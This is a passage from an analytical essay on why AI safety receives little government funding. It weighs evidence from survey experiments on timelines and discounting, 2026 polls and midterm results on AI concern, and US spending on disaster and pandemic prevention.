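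Menon and Zhang based the study on Trope and Liberman's theory, in *Temporal Construal*, that people picture distant events through a few abstract features and near ones in more concrete detail. A close date should therefore make losing one's job easier to imagine. Perhaps it does when the date comes from an employer, but a year mentioned in a short text about experts may not be enough to make anyone imagine it.

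The experiment also concerned jobs, and people might respond more strongly to a date for their own death, since someone who loses a job can look for another. Retraining and a basic income would not prevent a catastrophe, so the policy results are only loosely relevant to safety spending. The survey also came before public attention to AI rose in 2026, and a forecast of 2030 may be easier to believe now.

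### The dates people already have in mind

A forecast of early arrival can add little to the worries of people who already expect AI soon. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks American attitudes to AI, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Metaculus forecasters then expected AGI in nine years. If someone who shared the median respondent's view had read in 2024 that transformative AI would arrive in 2030, that date would have been later than she expected.

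These early dates may not mean much, because the survey left the terms undefined. Respondents put AGI three years before human-level AI, so many probably had something fairly modest in mind. The institute argued that if people expect such systems within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI laws. Large majorities in its survey supported restrictions, but Menon and Zhang's results give no reason to think that the early dates caused that support.

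Swedes gave very different answers when the question was more specific. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 adults in the summer and autumn of 2024. Only 28% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people, and those who did tended to put it more than 20 years away. Yet 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. It seems likely that many respondents had no settled view of what AI would do or when, although a machine could conceivably escape human control without being able to do every job.

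People who already think AI threatens them soon don't need an expert to tell them so. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, which would add up to about 67% over ten years if the risk stayed constant.

People can also expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to change their lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but also an unremarkable 2.5% annual economic growth rate and only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work. A short timeline gives people a selfish reason to worry only if they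 also believe that AI could seriously harm them.

### From worry to action

Even a message that changes people's opinions may not lead them to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They wrote three statements about automation and AI for an imaginary politician, who promised new jobs and higher productivity in one, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in another, and did both in the third. Each respondent read one statement or none, then could choose a petition to sign on Change.org.

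Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the gloomy statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, which the optimistic statement lowered by about 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits the optimistic and balanced statements better than the gloomy one. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. In a smaller follow-up survey about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

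Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, a gap much larger than any of these effects. Some of the gap may exist because the survey company would not let the researchers show the petition link until the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues also could not match signatures to the messages people had read, so their experiment shows how the messages changed people's intentions but not whether they changed the number of signatures.

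None of these messages mentioned extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared extinction with other themes in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person picked the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. It ranked only fourth even among people aged 18–24, one of the groups where it did better.

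The researchers give three psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first reason cannot fully explain the results, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better. The third fits better, because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas no AI has ever come close to wiping out humanity. However, the survey did not test any of the three directly.

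The study also did not test whether extinction ranked last because it seemed far away. The researchers describe existential risk as a diffuse or long-term threat, but they varied the subject of the messages and not the date of the danger. Respondents may instead have ranked extinction last because they thought it was unlikely or saw nothing they could do about it. Because respondents had to choose between messages, the method gives a ranking but cannot show whether even the best message would move many people to act.

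The answers by age suggest that people were thinking of others as well as themselves. Respondents aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, even though most people that age have retired. Messages about children also came second among people without children. If concern for family explains these results, a warning about what AI could do to someone's grandchildren may work better than one about when it could kill that person.

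### How much a ten-year delay should matter

People who believe in a danger might still worry less about it because it is years away. If they discount future harms at a yearly rate r, a harm T years away counts for 1/(1+r)^T as much as the same harm today.

| Yearly discount rate | 5 years away | 10 years away | 20 years away | 40 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 31% |
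| 7% | 71% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

*Weight of a future harm compared with the same harm today.*

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps about 74% of its weight. Someone would need a rate of 58% a year to reduce that weight to 1%, and a person that impatient would hardly save for retirement or repay a loan. Ordinary discounting therefore cannot explain why people would ignore a serious danger they expect within ten years.

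Death is slightly more complicated, because it takes away a series of future years. If a catastrophe killed a 40-year-old in ten years' time, and she would otherwise have lived to 80, she would lose 30 of her remaining 40 years. That is 75% of those years, or 63% of their value with 3% annual discounting. If the catastrophe came in 20 years, she would lose half her remaining years, or 36% of their discounted value. Discounting makes the later loss smaller, but it is still large.

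The same arithmetic makes Menon and Zhang's results more surprising. Their earliest date was 2026 and their latest was 2060. With a 3% annual discount rate, losing a job at the earlier date should seem about 2.7 times as bad as losing it at the later one, even before allowing for retirement. If readers had believed the dates and cared mainly about their own jobs, some groups should have been a good deal more worried than others.

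### Impatience or doubt

People may also give less weight to a distant benefit because they doubt it will arrive. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2012) reports an experiment designed to separate this doubt from impatience. Jacobs and Matthews described a reform of Social Security, the US public pension system, that would slightly raise taxes and cut benefits now to prevent larger tax rises and cuts later. They varied how soon Social Security would run into trouble without the reform.

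In an early version of the study, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), support among 1,067 Americans was 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the trouble was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. About half of that difference came between 5 and 10 years. The stated dates changed people's beliefs about when the trouble would start as well as their support, and they changed those beliefs much more than in Menon and Zhang's experiment, though not completely. The median estimate was 6 years among people who read 5, and 20 years among those who read 40.

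*Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews 2013), a summary of the research, reports that the delay mattered only to people with little trust in government. The delay also mattered less when respondents read that the reform would be easy to carry out. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that people were impatient or worried that they would die before the benefits came. They conclude that people mostly doubted that the reform would work or that later politicians would leave the money alone.

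The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on timing because researchers cannot assign trust at random, as they can dates, and people who trust the government may differ from others in many ways. A later Finnish experiment also found that trust made no difference to how much people minded a delay. Even the reassurance about the reform had only a small effect on how likely people thought it was to succeed.

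Doubt and impatience are hard to separate because they can produce the same behaviour. If a programme has a 5% chance of being abandoned each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A perfectly patient voter would therefore value a benefit it is due to deliver in ten years at about 60% of its full worth, as if she discounted the future at a little over 5% a year. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that the standard survey methods tend to mix attitudes to time with attitudes to risk.

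But impatience and doubt have different implications for AI. A shorter timeline makes protection more valuable to an impatient voter. For a doubtful voter, it leaves politicians less time to break their promises but also researchers less time to find out how to make AI safe. A voter could be convinced that AI may kill her within ten years and still oppose a safety budget because she expects the money to achieve nothing.

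It may be possible to remove some of this doubt. Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law reserved the money for those purposes. They were also more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government ran the project instead of Congress. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) argue in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make its promised benefits credible. In a blog post on that work, Jacobs attributes much of Americans' hostility to taxes to this kind of mistrust.

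### Whether people stop caring after their own lifetimes

The intergenerational explanation depends on people caring much less about what happens after they die. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) tested this in April 2023 with 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies to save lives, which differed in cost, purpose, number of lives saved and how long the benefits took to arrive. In one version, the benefits came within the respondent's lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

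People preferred benefits in their own lifetime. They were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits would come shortly after their death, and 14 points less likely if long after. The initial 8-point drop was not much larger than the further 6-point drop, which suggests that people prefer earlier benefits in general and that their own death is not a special cut-off. The number of lives saved mattered more than the date, and people preferred saving many lives later to saving fewer sooner.

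A policy that saves lives long after today's adults are dead would mostly save people not yet born, so these answers show more concern for future people than the intergenerational explanation assumes. But the choices cost respondents nothing, and even the most expensive policy, at £500 million, would cost only about £7 per person in Britain. Jacobs and Matthews found that delays mattered most when they encouraged people to think about what a policy would cost them now, so voters might be less generous to future people if they had to pay more.

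The experiments' results are better explained by disbelief and doubt than by indifference to people not yet born. Menon and Zhang could not get people to accept a new date, Jacobs and Matthews found that people were mistrustful where others had assumed they were impatient, and Barnfield's respondents were willing to save people they would never meet. I consider this conclusion tentative because two of the three studies were not about AI, and the one that was dealt with jobs.

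### An experiment on the risk of death

None of these studies gave people different dates for a danger to their own lives. In a better test, researchers would tell three groups that experts see, for example, a 5% chance of AI killing most of humanity, but would tell one group that the danger will come in 5 years, another in 20 and the third in 60. The stated chance would have to stay the same because a nearer danger may also sound more likely. They would also ask people to estimate the date and the risk before and after seeing the forecast, to check whether anyone believed it.

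Researchers should also tell a random half of each group about evidence that safety research can lower the risk. This would distinguish people who doubt that the research works from people who aren't concerned about the danger. Respondents could then divide a small sum of real money between themselves and a safety research fund. Asking them only whether they would sign a petition is less reliable, since few people who promise to sign one do so. The experiment would need about 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups given different arrival dates.

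If people hold back from donating mainly because they doubt that research would help, evidence that it works should raise donations whatever the arrival date. If they care mainly about their own survival, donations should fall as the expected date gets later, and fall soonest among old people, who have the fewest years left.

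## How concern about AI ranks when people vote

In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A month later, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. People can worry about a danger without choosing a candidate because of it, and politicians respond mainly to the concerns that decide votes. The gap may exist because the concern is shallow and people express it only because an interviewer asks, or because people are really concerned but can't see which candidate would do anything about it.

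### How many people are worried

The 73% comes from a Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. That figure includes the 38% who were very concerned. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed this.

Politico polled 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%.

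These answers depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival", and people can be concerned about that even if they think it very unlikely. In Jain's poll, only 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. That poll ran in May and June, before the September warnings, so some of the difference may be a real change of opinion. People may also have different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

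Support for a halt also depends on the options pollsters offer. When Politico offered two, 48% said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue probably want something milder, such as a slowdown.

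YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, concern about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Any given arrival date for powerful AI is now three years closer for both groups, so if a nearer danger were enough to make people worry, conservatives should have become more worried too. Party loyalty is a more likely cause of the difference, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, although conservatives may also doubt that powerful AI is coming soon.

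In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, and that most wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). This suggests that people are worried about AI, but the question did not cover whether they would vote against a politician over the issue.

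### When AI has to compete with other issues

Voters give AI much less weight when pollsters ask about it alongside other issues. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 85% named the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). These figures add up to 337%, so respondents named more than three of the five issues on average, but about two thirds did not name AI.

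From 1 to 19 October, Gallup asked registered voters how important each issue was to their vote for Congress. The economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest, as Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. Data-centre construction was extremely important to 30% of voters, and the situation in Iran to 47%.

The lowest figures come from questions that allow only one or two answers. The 3% for data centres comes from an October NBC News poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that on election day, about 40% of voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 30% named the state of democracy. That left roughly 30% for all other issues combined.

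An NBC exit poll appears to contradict this, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But voters could give that answer about any number of issues, and even more gave it about corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*).

| What people said | Share | Poll (all 2026) |
|---|---|---|
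| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September |
| AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | NBC exit poll, November |
| AI among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | AP-NORC, October |
| Data-centre construction extremely important to their vote | 30% | Gallup, October |
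| AI among their top two issues | 6% | Jain, May–June |
| AI data centres the most important issue facing the country | 3% | NBC News, October |

*The polls sampled different groups (all adults, registered voters or people who had just voted), so small differences between rows mean little.*

The best evidence that concern is shallow is that 17% of respondents told Politico the danger was almost certain, while only 6% in another poll put AI among their top two issues. Even if everyone in the 6% held that belief, nearly two thirds of the people who held it would have ranked at least two other issues higher. Someone who really expects AI to kill her family soon is unlikely to care more about petrol prices. Perhaps many of the 17% meant only that AI was almost certainly capable of destroying humanity, or expected it to happen long after their deaths. The two polls were also more than three months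 apart.

For people who think the risk is real but smaller, a low ranking can make sense even on selfish grounds, because a voter gains only from what a politician can change. If a voter's life is valued at $10 million, a law that cut her chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $100 to her, and a candidate who could take $500 off her yearly bills would offer more. If the law cut her risk by 1 in 1,000, it would be worth $10,000, and she should put it first. A voter who is very worried about AI but doubts that Congress can make it safer may therefore tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living.

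### What a worried answer costs

People can say they are concerned about AI without giving anything up. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned that they might slow AI down, but this was not a drawback for most respondents, since 77% of people in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. A tougher question would have mentioned something they would miss, such as cheaper services or better medicine.

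Asking people to act is a stricter test of their concern than asking their opinion. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, only about 3% of people signed a petition that almost 43% had said they would sign. If concern about extinction fell in the same proportion when people had to act, the 73% who expressed it would shrink to about 5%, close to the share who put AI among their top two issues. This comparison is only suggestive, because the petition was not about extinction and signing it would have changed very little.

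To measure what a policy is worth to people, economists often give each respondent a different cost, chosen at random, and ask whether they would vote for the policy at that price. For AI safety, the costs could range from $1 a year to about $900, the amount per American needed to spend 1% of GDP. The cost should be a tax earmarked for safety research, since Jacobs and Matthews found that earmarking made people more willing to pay. People tend to promise more in surveys than they actually pay, so the answers would be closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

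The low end of that range matters most for present budgets. A dollar a year from every American would raise about $330 million, 33 times the annual allocation of the US centre that tests advanced AI. A dollar from only the 38% of adults who are very concerned would raise about $100 million, ten times the centre's allocation. Someone who would pay only a dollar a year to avoid extinction is not deeply concerned. So shallow concern may explain why no country spends 1% of GDP on AI safety, but it is a poor explanation for why the US spends only 3 cents a person on the centre.

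Budgets this small may hardly depend on voters. Judith Chevalier's generous estimate of US spending on asteroid defence works out at about 90 cents per American a year, though probably few people have ever chosen a candidate because of asteroids. Officials and members of Congress can fund a small programme if they think it worthwhile and nobody objects. Since 86% of the public favours safety standards, fear of a voter backlash is probably not what keeps the centre's budget at $10 million.

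The comparison with Britain also suggests that public concern does not determine spending at this level. The UK AI Security Institute costs about $1.30 per British resident, over 40 times as much per head as the US centre. This is partly because Britain has fewer people, but the institute's total budget is also nearly nine times as large. Even if every British adult were worried about AI threatening human survival, the share would be only 1.4 times the American one. Britons could feel more strongly about it, but decisions by ministers and officials seem likelier to explain the gap in spending.

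### Why candidates seldom gain from the issue

However many people worry about an issue, a candidate gains from it only if some voters would change their vote over it, the candidates differ on it, and voters can tell who would act. Suppose a quarter of the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two issues, or 1.5% of all voters, would switch parties over it. If 60% of them prefer the Democrat on AI and 40% the Republican, the Democrat's net gain is 0.3% of the vote, enough to decide only a very close race.

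The parties in Congress differ little on AI safety. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide disagreement within a party, but a voter concerned about AI safety would have had trouble choosing a party on that basis.

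The public is a little more divided. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Support for a pause was 58% among Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. Most of the worried liberals already vote for Democrats, so to gain votes on this issue Democrats would have to win over worried Trump voters. Those voters would need to care about AI more than about everything else that made them vote for Trump.

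Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, which should make it easier to vote on a single issue. In June, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Political groups on opposite sides of the AI debate together spent about $23 million supporting or opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Voters who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have chosen either man, so the result is weak evidence of how much the issue matters to voters.

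### The November results

Data centres met the conditions that AI safety did not. Voters can see where a company plans to build one, and in many places they could vote on it directly, without having to trust a candidate to keep a promise. There were 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November, most of them bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning rules. Stan reports that 40 went against data centres, while Reason puts the number at 39.

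Unlike people answering a pollster, a town that votes to turn away a data centre gives up any jobs and tax revenue it would have brought. The results therefore support the view that people will act on concern about AI when they have a simple way to do it. But according to Reason, voters' main worry about data centres was higher electricity prices, a cost-of-living issue, rather than survival. A local ban also does little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the company can build somewhere else.

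It is also unclear whether data centres changed who won seats. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). But the group has an interest in that result, and voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue that year, with immigration the exception, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find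 Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026).

Reason, however, notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. They may have been running in harder seats. Reason's explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to distinguish themselves. By the same reasoning, AI safety could lose its electoral value if both parties adopted it, although its supporters would presumably welcome the agreement.

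Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre in their community but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They did so even though the issue was close to home and the parties visibly differed on it. A more distant and abstract danger would probably change even fewer votes.

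Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters on its scale. Judging whether supporting AI hurt them requires knowing how many Republican boosters won equally close races. If 13 of every 15 Republicans in such races were boosters, then boosters lost no more often than the others. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for the Center for AI Safety and would have reason to claim a victory, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the elections to Congress.

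### What Congress has done

Large majorities in the polls did not produce a law before the election. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled and that it was uncertain whether senators could introduce a bill before the election. Two days earlier, Quinnipiac had finished interviews for a poll in which 86% supported safety standards.

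The stalled talks are consistent with either shallow or deep concern among voters. Senators risked nothing by letting the talks stall if the concern is shallow, and they were still fairly safe if it is deep, because talks between the two parties fail in private and each can blame the other. A recorded vote on a safety bill would let voters see which senators opposed it.

It is too early to say how the election will change policy, because the new Congress does not sit until January. Democrats will control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, even though AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Investors seem to expect some effect, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, but they may have been reacting to the prospect of limits on building data centres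 rather than new safety rules.

Voters have given the new members of Congress priorities other than AI. An AP-NORC poll in October found that supporters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). If Trump vetoes a safety law, Congress will need two thirds of both chambers to override him. Funding is easier to pass, because Congress could add $100 million for the US testing centre to a spending bill that the president needs for other reasons. That would multiply the centre's budget by eleven, and AI would not have to be anyone's main reason to vote.

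## Whether governments fund prevention when voters are the ones at risk

The United States has underspent on preventing hurricanes, floods and epidemics, even though they kill people who can already vote. This is evidence against the view that governments neglect catastrophic risks mainly because most of the victims are unborn. From 1985 to 2004, federal agencies spent $195 million a year preparing for natural disasters and $3.05 billion a year on relief, although each dollar of preparation prevented several dollars of damage. After Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Congress approved very little new money to prevent another pandemic.

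### What wins votes after a disaster

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters give presidents a reason to prepare for disasters. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they compared the vote for the president's party in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with federal disaster spending there over the previous three years. They accounted for lasting differences between counties, national swings, recent disaster damage and the party's previous result.

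Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, at an average of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect was only about 15% of the estimated effect of relief.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and $15 in all, after discounting later savings and allowing for flood defences to wear out. The margin of error is wide, at roughly $3 to $27, and the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average if agencies had already chosen the best projects. But the estimate covers only property and crops, so any lives saved are an additional benefit. Nearly half of the benefit arrives within one election cycle, so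 most of the people who gain are alive when the government spends the money.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without firefighting grants | Preparedness, with firefighting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

*Federal spending per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.*

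Relief had much the same effect on voters whether it came in the final year before an election or earlier, although short-sighted voters should respond most to money spent just before they vote. Voters also gave no more credit for preparedness projects that were larger or that a president had started and finished within one term.

Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief spending only when it went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris won no votes, even though that work also follows a disaster and is easy to see. So voters may have been rewarding money they received themselves rather than relief in general. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would have rewarded those payments too.

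### Whether voters oppose prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but election results cannot show whether voters dislike preparedness or have never heard of it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. A follow-up in 2023 gave similar results.

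The researchers also described an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Referendum results also suggest that voters support prevention, but the evidence is weaker. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven state referendums that legislatures had called on preventing natural disasters. About eight would have passed at the usual rate of 75%, so prevention was roughly as popular as other measures.

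The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom know who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had done, whereas few real voters could name a levee the president had funded. Gilens and colleagues also cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes that has little reason to advertise a flood defence, so voters don't hear about it or reward it.

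One federal programme offers some evidence that voters reward spending on prevention. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share held up about 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. The government did not choose the communities at random, so something else may explain the difference.

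Publicity may not be enough where people doubt that prevention works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. Severe floods hit the region almost every year. Respondents rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but when told that a candidate's preparedness efforts had worked, they valued them about as much as effective relief. Jacobs and Matthews found similar doubt among Americans considering pension reform.

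French voters behaved much like the Americans in Healy and Malhotra's study. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, examined mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans reduced the damage to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them. Whatever people tell pollsters, past elections give politicians little reason to spend on prevention.

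### Pandemics before and after Covid-19

The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, or $9 per person, according to Shulman and Thornley. Their source, *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson 2018), examined the president's budget request, so actual spending may have differed. The $3 billion is about 300 times the present allocation of the US centre that tests advanced AI. Pandemics are a much more familiar danger, and large public health agencies already existed to spend the money.

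The 2019 budget was still very small compared with the possible loss. Shulman and Thornley cite an October 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. The estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, about half the eventual number. If a pandemic this damaging comes once a century, the average loss is $160 billion a year, more than 50 times the 2019 budget.

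A large expected loss justifies a large budget only if the money can reduce the loss. Shulman and Thornley think the government could easily lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8%. That reduction would be worth $32 billion a year, and they expect their proposed measures to cost less.

Covid-19 showed that a pandemic could threaten living voters. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years to reduce biological risks. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending. The Build Back Better bill included another $2.7 billion, but Congress dropped that money when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act. If a pandemic costs $16 trillion, lowering the chance of one by just 1 in 8,000 is worth $2 billion.

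By early 2025, funding to prevent pandemics was still not much higher than in 2019. More recently, the federal government has cut disaster relief and prevention programmes, including some run by its emergency agency, FEMA, leaving states and cities to pay more. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) presents the survey findings as a reason for local officials to spend more without fearing a backlash.

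Public opposition does not explain the small sums. In the 2021 survey, most Trump voters, and most people with little trust in government, said the federal government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic like Covid-19. Support for more spending on disaster prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale over the next two years, but people still preferred prevention to relief. Congress could drop the $2.7 billion because few voters would notice, even if most would have wanted to keep it.

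### Why an emergency gets more than a precaution

During the pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%, and Jones uses this comparison to argue for spending on AI safety. At today's average income, 4% is about $3,400 per person, nearly 400 times what the government spent per person on biosecurity in 2019.

That contrast is too stark, because the 4% was mainly economic activity lost as people cut back to protect themselves, not money Congress approved, and Jones doubts it was the right amount. Pandemics are also rare, while prevention needs funding every year. Spread over a century, $3,400 comes to $34 a year, less than four times the $9 for biosecurity.

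But the 4% shows that people will make large sacrifices when they can protect themselves directly. Someone who stayed at home in April 2020 lowered her own risk that week, whatever her neighbours did. By contrast, someone who pays taxes for vaccine research gets almost exactly the same protection as someone who avoids paying. Covid-19 was also killing people every day, so she did not have to imagine the danger or trust a forecast.

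Successful prevention is almost impossible for voters to see, whereas a president who sends cheques after a hurricane can point to the people who received them. If a programme cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, the chance of one during a four-year term falls from 3.9% to 3.2%. The programme would prevent a pandemic in only about one term in 130, and voters in that term would see only that no pandemic had happened.

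### Defence and aviation

Governments do sometimes spend heavily on prevention. The United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence, partly to deter attacks that may never come, and it invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Healy and Malhotra see airport security as an exception because it is so visible. Similarly, in their spending figures, new firefighting grants, mostly related to terrorism, raised total preparedness spending to twice its level before the 2000 election, even though the rest of the preparedness budget fell by two thirds.

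Defence is harder to explain, because voters don't see an attack that deterrence prevented, just as they don't see a flood that never happened. But people can easily picture a foreign enemy, and many remember past wars. Military spending also pays soldiers and contractors in many congressional districts, who will notice if Congress cuts it. Far fewer jobs depend on a programme to monitor wastewater for new viruses.

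Airlines have a commercial reason to prevent crashes, because passengers can choose a competitor. Crashes are also small enough to learn from. After an accident that kills 200 people, investigators can examine the wreckage and manufacturers can fix thousands of similar aircraft.

These cases are evidence against the general claim that democracies cannot pay for prevention. They fit the intergenerational explanation because they protect people alive today, but floods and pandemics also threaten people alive today, and governments neglect those dangers. Some other factor must explain why governments take some dangers seriously and neglect others. The most likely factors are how visible the protection is and whether anyone gains privately from paying for it.

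### How far the comparison reaches AI

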